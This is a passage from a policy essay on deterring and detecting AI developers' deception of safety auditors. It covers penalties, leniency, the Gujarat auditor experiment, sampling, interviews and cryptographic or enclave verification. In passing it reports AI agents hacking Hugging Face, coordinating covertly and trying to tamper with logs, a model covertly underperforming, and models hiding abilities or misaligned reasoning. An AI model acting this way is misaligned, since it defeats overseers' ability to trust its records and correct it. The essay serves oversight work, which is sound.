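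A **public correction** deters lies meant to protect the developer's reputation. The developer would have to say what it told the auditor, what was true and which conclusions changed. Some technical details might have to wait, because revealing a weakness before the developer fixed it could hurt users. Under the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier that found a developer's earlier report to the Commerce Department materially misleading would have seven days to tell the department and the developer. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish a correction.

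**Suspending a release** takes away the head start that the developer lied to get. If the lie brought the release forward by three months, a three-month suspension would roughly cancel the gain. With a 20% chance of exposure, though, the suspension would have to last more than 15 months to deter the lie. A long suspension could also badly hurt users who depend on the model, such as a clinic that uses it to manage patient records. A regulator could reduce the damage by suspending only the dangerous feature or making the developer go back to an earlier version that had passed an honest audit.

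The FRONTIER bill would allow this kind of limited suspension. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for particular users, purposes or channels of access. A first order would last at most 45 days, and later ones 90 days each. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. However, the Secretary could issue an order only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, so proof that the developer had lied to its auditor would not be enough.

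Losing government contracts would deter developers that sell to governments, but Brundage and colleagues note that not all developers do. It could also leave a government department with a worse or more expensive model. Losing insurance would matter most if customers insisted on insured suppliers, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy AI systems. But if an insurer cancelled the cover because the developer had lied, nobody might be able to compensate injured users. It would be better for the insurer to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer.

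A **compulsory deeper audit**, even at AAL-3, would cost only several million dollars a year, which is very little compared with a $200 million gain. It is useful because it makes the next lie easier to detect. If it raised the chance of detection from 20% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter a second lie of the same size would fall from $1 billion to about $222 million. The FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Deeper audits could mainly hurt other developers, who would have to wait longer for the few qualified auditors.

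### Managers and auditors

A company's fine falls on its shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the lie, while the manager who told it may have collected a bonus and left. Personal liability reaches that manager, and the penalty can be much smaller than a company's fine because the manager gains less from the lie. If an early release earns a manager a $2 million bonus and the chance of exposure is 20%, a penalty above $10 million would deter the lie. If the chance were 90%, about $2.2 million would be enough. Few managers could pay $10 million, which is one argument for prison sentences or professional bans in the worst cases.

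Financial reporting provides a precedent. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports personally. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful. It is hard to tell how much more honest this has made executives, because the same law also tightened oversight of auditors and rules on internal controls.

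The evidence about auditors' signatures is more direct. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. The Illinois General Assembly has required lead auditors to sign AI audit reports, and the FRONTIER bill would too. Neither measure requires anyone at the developer to certify the evidence. A written representation signed by a named senior manager would fill that gap, although the research on auditors doesn't show that it would work as well.

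Personal liability may punish individuals for giving in to pressure from the company. If a chief executive says the release date can't move, the head of safety may feel unable to refuse to sign. Both whoever gave the instruction and whoever signed should therefore be liable, but a manager who told the auditor about the problem should have a defence. The company should pay too, so that it can't escape by blaming one employee, and the law should stop it from reimbursing the manager's fine. Even then, senior managers would probably shift some of the risk to junior staff by asking them to certify parts of the evidence.

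Disqualification avoids the reimbursement problem, because a company can't serve a ban on a manager's behalf. A regulator could bar the manager from signing representations or running a safety team for several years, which would deter people who value a career in the field. But the ban could deprive the developer of rare expertise that makes its models safer, and it would achieve little if the manager kept making the decisions while a colleague signed.

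An auditor that did competent work should not share the penalty for a lie it was told. Auditors have much less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors facing large claims may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They also warn against protecting auditors so completely that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. The FRONTIER bill would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That would protect even a verifier that carelessly accepted an obvious forgery, so victims would depend on the developer's ability to pay.

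### Leniency for early correction

Heavy penalties may also lead developers to look for fewer problems or tell their auditors less. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors paid for an investigation of its own plant and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although state regulators would never have found the emissions themselves. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to investigate their own plants.

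Coors faced a penalty for its emissions, not for lying about them. A penalty for deceiving auditors should not affect a developer that finds a failed test and reports it. But the objection still applies to a developer that discovers one of its earlier answers was false, because correcting the answer reveals a possible offence.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a civil penalty into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company gained from it. It waives all of the first part if the company found the violation through a systematic search, reported it within 21 days, corrected it, normally within 60 days, and met several other conditions. If the company met all of these conditions except the systematic search, the EPA reduces the first part by 75%. It can still recover the gain in either case. It doesn't give these reductions for repeat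 violations, violations that caused serious harm, or problems the company found through monitoring the law already required.

A developer that confesses should still have to return the $200 million gain. Otherwise, it could lie, collect the money and then ask for leniency. But recovering the gain means that the penalty for silence has to be higher than the minimum needed for deterrence. With a $1 billion penalty and a 20% chance of exposure, staying silent costs the developer $200 million on average, the same as confessing and returning the gain. With a $1.5 billion penalty, silence costs $300 million on average, so confession is cheaper. Under a $1 million cap, silence costs only $200,000 on average, so an offer of leniency is worth almost nothing.

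The EPA's experience suggests that companies will disclose violations, but mostly minor ones. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, compared with 17% of those found through ordinary enforcement. The fines before any discount also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. In one group of 600 violations, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

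Later figures fit this pattern. EHS Daily Advisor quotes the EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and that it refused leniency fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or imminent danger. The EPA may have applied the exclusion generously, or companies with serious violations may seldom have confessed because they knew they would get no reduction.

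Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, they found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse histories. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports Short's conclusion that watching companies does more than warning them to make these commitments work. A developer that confesses to misleading its auditor should therefore still face a closer audit, particularly if it has misled an auditor before.

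An AI rule could copy the EPA's 21-day limit. The 21 days begin when anyone at the company has a reasonable basis for believing a violation may have occurred, so the company can't wait for a complete investigation before reporting it. A similar rule for test results would have required OpenAI to send a preliminary note to any auditor relying on GPT-6 Astra's work by 10 September, about eight weeks before OpenAI published its findings.

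The exclusion for serious harm would be a mistake in AI. Confession matters most from a developer that has lied about a biological weapons filter, and refusing any reduction in the sanction gives that developer a reason to stay silent. It would be better to offer it a smaller reduction, while still requiring it to return the gain and compensate anyone injured.

Leniency can't stop a developer from refusing a voluntary audit altogether. A legal duty to be audited would, and governments could make refusal expensive by buying only audited models. Auditors can also discourage developers from refusing particular requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors are already allowed to do.

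### A graded scale

The size of a penalty depends heavily on whether it is based on the developer's gain, the damage to the audit or the danger to users. Friedman (1981) contrasts penalties based on the offender's gain with those based on the victim's loss. For the second kind, he quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's formula, which divides the social cost of the offence by the chance that the offender will be punished.

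Suppose a lie to an auditor damages an audit that would cost $1 million to repeat, and creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack causing $100 billion of harm. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the penalty must be five times the harm for the expected penalty to equal the harm. That could mean a penalty of $5 million if we count only the cost of repeating the audit, or $500 million if we count only the expected harm from an attack.

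| What sets the penalty | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's gain | $200 million ÷ 20% | $1 billion |
| Process harm, measured by the cost of repeating the audit | $1 million ÷ 20% | $5 million |
| Downstream harm, measured by the expected injury | $100 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 20% | $500 million |

The $5 million figure leaves out the loss of trust in other audits. That loss may be the larger part of the process harm, but nobody knows how to price it. The $500 million figure is also too low to deter the lie. A supporter of Posner's formula could accept that because the developer gains more than others are expected to lose, and Becker's model also counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society. This reasoning is unconvincing here because the estimate of the danger could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and because the developer could have argued openly for an early release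 instead of lying.

If the developer paid only after an attack, the chance of paying would be at most one in 1,000, so the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion, five times the annual turnover of the developer in the example.

The developer's gain is therefore the best starting point for a penalty, with an addition for danger. This fits the mixed view described earlier, which grades a lie by the risk it created. A possible scale would be:

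| Conduct | Money | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Careless false statement | Return of any gain, the cost of repeating the affected tests and, for a serious danger, a modest fine | Public correction |
| Reckless or deliberate deception, where the claim is true or the danger is minor | At least 1.5 times the gain divided by the chance of detection | Withdrawal of the opinion and a deeper audit |
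| Reckless or deliberate deception about a danger that could kill many people | At least twice the gain divided by the chance of detection | Also limits on the release, and personal penalties for the managers responsible |

The multiples of 1.5 and 2 are judgements. Both must exceed 1 so that confessing costs less than staying silent, and the higher one reflects the greater danger. The penalty for an invented log that supported a true claim and saved $2 million of testing would be at least $15 million at a 20% chance of detection. The penalty for the lie worth $200 million, if it concerned a weapons filter, would be at least $2 billion at the same chance of detection, or about $444 million at a 90% chance. Prompt confession would reduce either penalty, but never below the gain.

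A regulator could set one estimated chance of detection for each assurance level, since it couldn't estimate the chance separately for every lie. A developer that had allowed only an AAL-1 audit would face a much larger penalty multiple than one that had accepted AAL-3, which would give developers a reason to choose the deeper audit. The $1 million and $3 million caps in the state laws make this impossible. Until legislators raise them, the sanctions most likely to deter a large developer are those that customers and auditors can write into their contracts, such as cancelled sales and a publicly withdrawn opinion.

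## How should an audit be organised so that deception is found?

The best evidence on how to make audits more honest comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment changed who chose the factories' pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

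### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required many heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's water and air, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

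But each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew the rate of these back-checks but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy.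 The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it. The back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points but didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

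Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, so it depends partly on a few extreme readings in the old system. The dirtiest factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Nobody has comparable power under the White House Accord, so an honest AI audit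 might change a developer's behaviour less.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have some weaker evidence that two of the parts mattered on their own. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their factories. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if lenient auditors still get rehired, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

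### What may not carry over to AI

In Gujarat the auditors themselves misreported, so factories had no need to deceive them. An AI developer may have to deceive an honest auditor, and a back-checker who receives the same altered log or specially prepared model will make the same mistake as the auditor. A back-check in AI therefore needs its own evidence, such as a sample of records the back-checker draws independently.

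The unannounced visits are a more useful model. Auditors in both systems scheduled their visits in advance, and the researchers note that a factory could have run its pollution controls harder on the day of the audit. A surprise back-check can expose this staging too, although it doesn't by itself show whether the factory or the auditor was at fault.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model. Two competent people who sample the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar results. OpenAI's 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5 includes METR's estimate that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours 15 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for this "time horizon" ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, so a result of 90 minutes from a second evaluator would not have been evidence against METR or OpenAI. AI back-checks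 will work better on simpler questions, such as whether a test ever ran, whether its score matches the transcripts and whether a filter is switched on.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Developers choose their own auditors under both the Accord and the Illinois law. Illinois bans payment by result, but an auditor who reports a developer's lie could still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable opinion, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat had certificates, time limits and severe penalties, and its auditors still sold false reports to the factories that hired them. The Gujarat experiment better supports another of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations, to look urgently for ways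 of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Large developers could pay into a pool that an independent body would use to hire auditors at a flat fee. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six Accord companies would cost $6 million a year, and back-checking a fifth of the work might add another $1.2 million. Expertise and secrecy would be bigger problems than the money. If auditors were assigned at random, a cybersecurity firm could end up judging a biology test, and an auditor who moved between rivals would learn the secrets of each. The body could reduce both problems by drawing only from auditors qualified in the subject and letting developers object to specific conflicts of interest.

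Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be well suited to run the pool and the back-checks. Organisations that expect to seek accreditation, including some of the co-authors' employers, should not write the entry requirements.

An auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But AI companies give it a lot of free access to their models, and it can't examine their internal systems without permission. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back. Auditors should therefore have a right of access for a fixed term as well as independent payment.

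Independent selection makes auditors more willing to report obstruction and selective disclosure, which they often notice but may be reluctant to raise. It doesn't uncover lies by itself. Paying auditors for accuracy might also help. In Illinois, a bonus for agreeing with a back-check would have to state clearly that it rewards accuracy whatever the verdict.

### Setting the scope

A developer that decides what the auditor may examine can hide a problem without making a false statement. An investigation at OpenAI shows how much the scope matters, although nothing suggests that OpenAI set the scope to deceive anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent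 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope, when about 1,200 agents were using the board (Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators told readers that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only what they were able to examine, so readers can't learn from it whether something equally important happened on 6 or 14 July.

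According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. METR does this work and would benefit from better access, but its request to run the models is hard to fault, because an investigator who can't run a model has no good way to test the developer's explanation of why it misbehaved.

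It would be better for the developer to give the auditor a signed inventory of its models, where they run and all known incidents, and for the auditor to choose what to examine. If the developer left out a system, the inventory would be a false statement. The inventory also has to be based on good records. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted to argue that it had found no worrying ones.

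Auditors should also be free to compare notes. During the same review, METR received permission to speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Such conversations can reveal that a developer gave two evaluators different answers or different versions of a model, but they currently require the developer's consent.

An audit with a wide scope takes longer and exposes more of the developer's secrets, and the auditor could waste weeks on something irrelevant. The developer should therefore be able to refuse a request, provided it does so in writing and the published report lists the refusal and the reason.

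### Records and random samples

An auditor who reads a log in the system that produced it has better evidence than one who receives a copy from the developer's staff. Direct access helps expose invented, altered or missing records, but it takes engineers' time and requires an auditor who understands the system.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, partly on the basis of its own estimates of the effective computing power it had used in training. In its 2025 review, METR found these estimates important but could not directly verify them. With access to the training records, METR might have been able to repeat the calculation.

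Even a genuine log can be incomplete, like the one that recorded no alerts while Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. An auditor could have found the gap without reading any conversations by comparing the number of exchanges on those platforms with the number the classifiers had checked. Financial auditors similarly compare a company's sales with its deliveries.

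Models may also interfere with the records. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. Cryptographic and hardware checks could make some tampering easier to detect.

No auditor can trace every record to its source, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction q of the records are false and the auditor recognises a fraction r of the false ones, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n records from a large file is:

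P = 1 − (1 − qr)^n

If 2% of the records are false and the auditor would recognise any false record they checked, a sample of 150 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls quickly when false records are rarer or more convincing.

| Share of records that are false | Chance of finding one in 150 if the auditor recognises all | If the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
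| 2% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 7% |

If tracing each record to its source takes two hours, one person needs about eight weeks to trace 150 records. That fits within an AAL-2 audit but would take up much of an AAL-1 engagement.

The auditor must draw the sample from a complete list that the developer can no longer change. If staff choose the 150 records, or remove some from the list first, the calculation is meaningless. Random sampling is also the wrong way to look for a single disastrous event. Anthropic's second search for cybersecurity break-ins found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. If each incident had left one transcript, a random sample of 150 would have had about a 1 in 800,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor should therefore examine every record behind the most important claims and use sampling for the rest.

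### Unannounced requests

A developer that knows the date of a test can prepare for it. Suppose its filter is strict during the week of the annual audit and loose for the other 51 weeks. A scheduled audit will always find the strict version, while a check on a random day has a 98% chance of finding the loose one. More checks are needed if the problem is present less often. If a filter is off for 10% of the year, checks on 12 random days have a 72% chance of finding it off at least once.

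The auditor can make some of these checks through an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know about, and compare the answers with those of the model supplied for the audit. This is one of the best ways to expose an unrepresentative model or setting. A difference gives the auditor a specific question to ask, but it doesn't prove deception, because developers update their products often.

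Surprise requests for documents make it harder to fake records. A developer with good files can produce a genuine test log quickly, but inventing one that agrees with the transcripts, computing bills and staff calendar takes much longer. An honest company may also be slow, for example because the only engineer who can find the file is on holiday, so auditors should respond to a missed deadline by looking more closely, not by accusing the company.

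These requests interrupt people's work, and a security team could mistake an auditor for an intruder. The developer and auditor could limit the number of requests each quarter and name one senior contact who can confirm the auditor's identity without alerting the team being examined. As in Gujarat, they should announce the rate of checks but not the dates. Even a modest rate makes repeated deception risky. If an auditor independently checks each record with a probability of 20%, a developer that falsifies ten records has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

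### Interviews and tips

Employees can tell an auditor about things that were never logged, such as an instruction to leave out a failed test. In its 2024 study of fraud at work, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips uncovered 43% of cases and external audits only 3%. Most of those cases involved people stealing from or cheating their own employers, so the results may not apply to a lie that benefits the company. But the figures suggest that auditors should make it easy for people to contact them.

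METR tried private interviews at Anthropic in 2025. The company had already given written answers about how it trained and tested its models. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen those answers, so that it could check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, who did not contradict the written answers on any important point.

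One interview is very weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would admit it, one randomly chosen interview would have a 10% chance of revealing the lie, and 20 would have an 88% chance. An auditor should choose most interviewees from a full staff list, because volunteers may be unusually loyal or unusually unhappy.

METR also asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related failures to follow its safety framework. The answer was useful, but a company hiding a problem could have given the same one. An auditor should run its own reporting channel, outside the developer's computer systems and open to current staff, former employees and contractors.

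Interviews and tips can expose selective disclosure, invented records and a failure to correct an earlier answer. They are inexpensive but can put an employee at serious risk, particularly in California, where the AI law doesn't clearly protect someone who talks to an auditor. A tip can also be mistaken or malicious. The auditor should use it to decide which record to examine next, and leave an accusation out of the report until other evidence supports it.

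### Checks after release

A developer may pass an audit honestly and change the model a week later. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at intervals, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. They would use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and settings.

Once a day, the auditor's software could send a harmless test message, which the classifier is supposed to block, through every route by which people use the model. If the auditor had known about the contractor platforms, this simple check would probably have exposed the failure there within a day instead of eleven months. It would also catch a developer that deliberately loosened its filter after the audit, and make it hard for the developer to claim it didn't know about the change.

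Permanent access makes an auditor a target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor connected to six developers would be a more attractive target. The software should therefore record settings and the answers to its own test messages, but not customers' conversations. It will also produce false alarms. If it makes 1,000 checks a day and wrongly reports a problem in 0.1% of them, someone will have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

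### Written representations

Some facts are too expensive, too secret or too old for an auditor to check. Financial auditors ask managers for written representations about such facts. METR introduced something similar when it evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025. METR had about three weeks, and its test results could have been misleading if OpenAI had trained the model to conceal its abilities. It therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm.

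OpenAI published a summary of some of its answers. It stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results and no internal technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public report on GPT-5 left out further details and the specific wording of the checklist, but that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

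METR later published the similar checklist it gave Anthropic. Most items cover specific points, such as whether the developer has seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training. One is a general statement that METR has received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

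The checklist led to at least one important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but METR would probably have relied on a false assumption if it had not asked for details.

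The printed checklist has the company confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer, but doesn't include a signature. A signature would make a named person responsible and give that person a reason to ask questions before answering. If an answer turned out to be false, the signature would also help show who gave it and when. A useful form would have the signer list the people consulted and the records checked, since "to the best of my knowledge" means little from a manager who hasn't consulted anyone. For technical answers, the engineer who did the work should sign as well as the senior manager.

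A manager who is willing to deceive an auditor will probably also be willing to sign a false answer. ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written representations, therefore never treats these signed statements as sufficient evidence on their own, though it requires auditors to obtain them. If managers refuse to provide the required ones, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. AI auditors could easily adopt both rules. The main danger is that, in a short audit, the auditor will accept signed answers in place of tests they could have run.

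### When the auditor suspects deception

An auditor who finds a test log with impossible dates doesn't yet know whether someone invented it, a clock was wrong or a model altered the file. The IAASB's revised standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires financial auditors to investigate further if they have reason to think that a document may not be authentic, and AI auditors could do the same.

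An auditor who finds a false record should first copy the evidence before anyone can change it. One false record in a random sample of 150 is consistent with a false rate of up to about 3%, or around 300 records in a file of 10,000, so the auditor should then draw a larger sample and examine everything else that came from the same person or system. If an AI model prepared the evidence, someone should repeat the work with a different model, because the first may have covertly underperformed in the way OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

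Next, the auditor should ask for an explanation from someone senior to the people who may be involved. Financial auditors ordinarily go at least one level higher, and take the matter to the board if they suspect senior managers. The Accord requires an independent board committee, and audit contracts should let the auditor contact its members without going through the chief executive. The developer should have a fair chance to respond within a fixed number of days, because a wrong answer can have an innocent explanation, as Anthropic's correction about its training shows.

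The auditor must then decide what to do about its opinion.

| What the auditor has found | What should happen to the opinion |
|---|---|
| A false record that the developer explains and corrects, with no others in a larger sample | Keep it and describe the correction |
| False evidence for one claim, with independent support for the others | Qualify it by stating which claim lacks reliable support |
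| Deception by senior managers, or a refusal to let the auditor investigate | Decline to give one, or resign and explain why |
| Deception discovered after publication | Withdraw it publicly if its main conclusion no longer has support |

A published opinion should be easy to revise. When METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic report in May, it published the original and new versions together, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another update if Anthropic's final text contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Nobody had accused Anthropic of deceit, but after a deception the same procedure would show readers which conclusions had changed.

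If an auditor resigns quietly, the developer could hire another who knows nothing about the problem. The contract should therefore let the outgoing auditor warn its successor and publish its reasons for resigning. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic read METR's 2025 review before publication, on the informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. Anthropic kept to this and made no changes. Such an understanding would be much less dependable if the review said the company had lied, so it should be a written term of the contract.

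The last step is to tell the authorities. Under ISA 240, financial auditors must consider whether the law requires them to report fraud to someone outside the company, and a legal duty can override their duty of confidentiality. Most AI auditors have no comparable legal duty, although the FRONTIER bill would require licensed verifiers to report to the Commerce Department. Until the law changes, each audit contract should let the auditor give evidence of suspected deception to a named authority, such as the state attorney general, despite its confidentiality terms. The auditor could send details of a dangerous weakness through a secure channel.

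The auditor should normally wait for the board's response before reporting outside the company, because a mistaken accusation could seriously harm an honest developer. It shouldn't wait if people are in immediate danger or if managers appear to be destroying evidence. In either case, it needs to report only the false record and the claim that depended on it.

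## What can technical verification prove without trusting the developer?

An auditor would like to check three things without relying on the developer's word: that the tested model is the one the developer released, that the reported test ran on that model, and that the developer's records are complete and unaltered. Existing tools can establish the first two for some models, with considerable overhead. They can also show that nobody has altered a record since a certain date, but they can't show that the records are complete.

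### Fingerprints and sealed records

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can give its auditor the hash of a model's weights before the test. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can't later present different weights as the ones it hashed.

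The hash of the audited file doesn't prove that users reach the same model, because a developer could supply that hash while serving a different file. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". Someone other than the developer therefore has to check which file is running. The commitment should also cover more than the weights, since a different hidden prompt or a looser filter can change the product while the weights stay the same. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design that also commits the developer to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing each word.

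Hashes can protect logs too. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the developer regularly sends the latest hash to the auditor. If anyone altered an old entry, the later hashes would change and no longer match those the auditor already holds. Hashing takes very little time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to every intermediate value in a run of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, took 5.8 milliseconds.

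An entry that was false when someone wrote it is still false after the log is sealed. One remedy is to repeat part of the work. *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines sealed records with selective replay to audit outsourced fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). A sealed log can also be incomplete. Sealing the empty alert log from Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have exposed the gap.

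### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses one to run a safety test:

1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
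2. The developer and the auditor check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of software they trust.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and grading code. Neither can read what the other has sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the code to the score.
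5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

The developer can then serve the public from another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model and its score. In principle, this establishes that the test ran and that users are getting the tested model.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Much of the difference came from the enclave's lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with one to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an auditor who tested only a compressed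 copy might underestimate the full model's abilities.

Later work has overcome some of these limits. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The paper cites an overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from an earlier Nvidia article, not the pilot. The main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

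Enclaves still require trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the software they run. Researchers have found weaknesses in several kinds of secure chip, but an auditor can refuse any chip whose built-in software is out of date. The Google pilot also required trust in Google. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary, and they couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm what it contained. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

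An enclave is meant to protect its users from a dishonest cloud company, unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, the cloud company, Google, had also developed the model. AVERI, the auditing institute that supplied the encrypted questions and graded the answers, knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. That was reasonable for a first demonstration, but an auditor who suspected Google of deception would want a different company to run the enclave and verify its report. The paper also doesn't describe any check that the public was using the same weights that were tested.

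Commercial services have begun to address that last problem. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud offers AI inside secure hardware and publishes a list of the versions of the model, its software and its system prompt that Microsoft has approved. Customers can check the hardware's report against that list. An auditor could do the same if the list included the hash of the model the auditor had tested.

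### Zero-knowledge proofs

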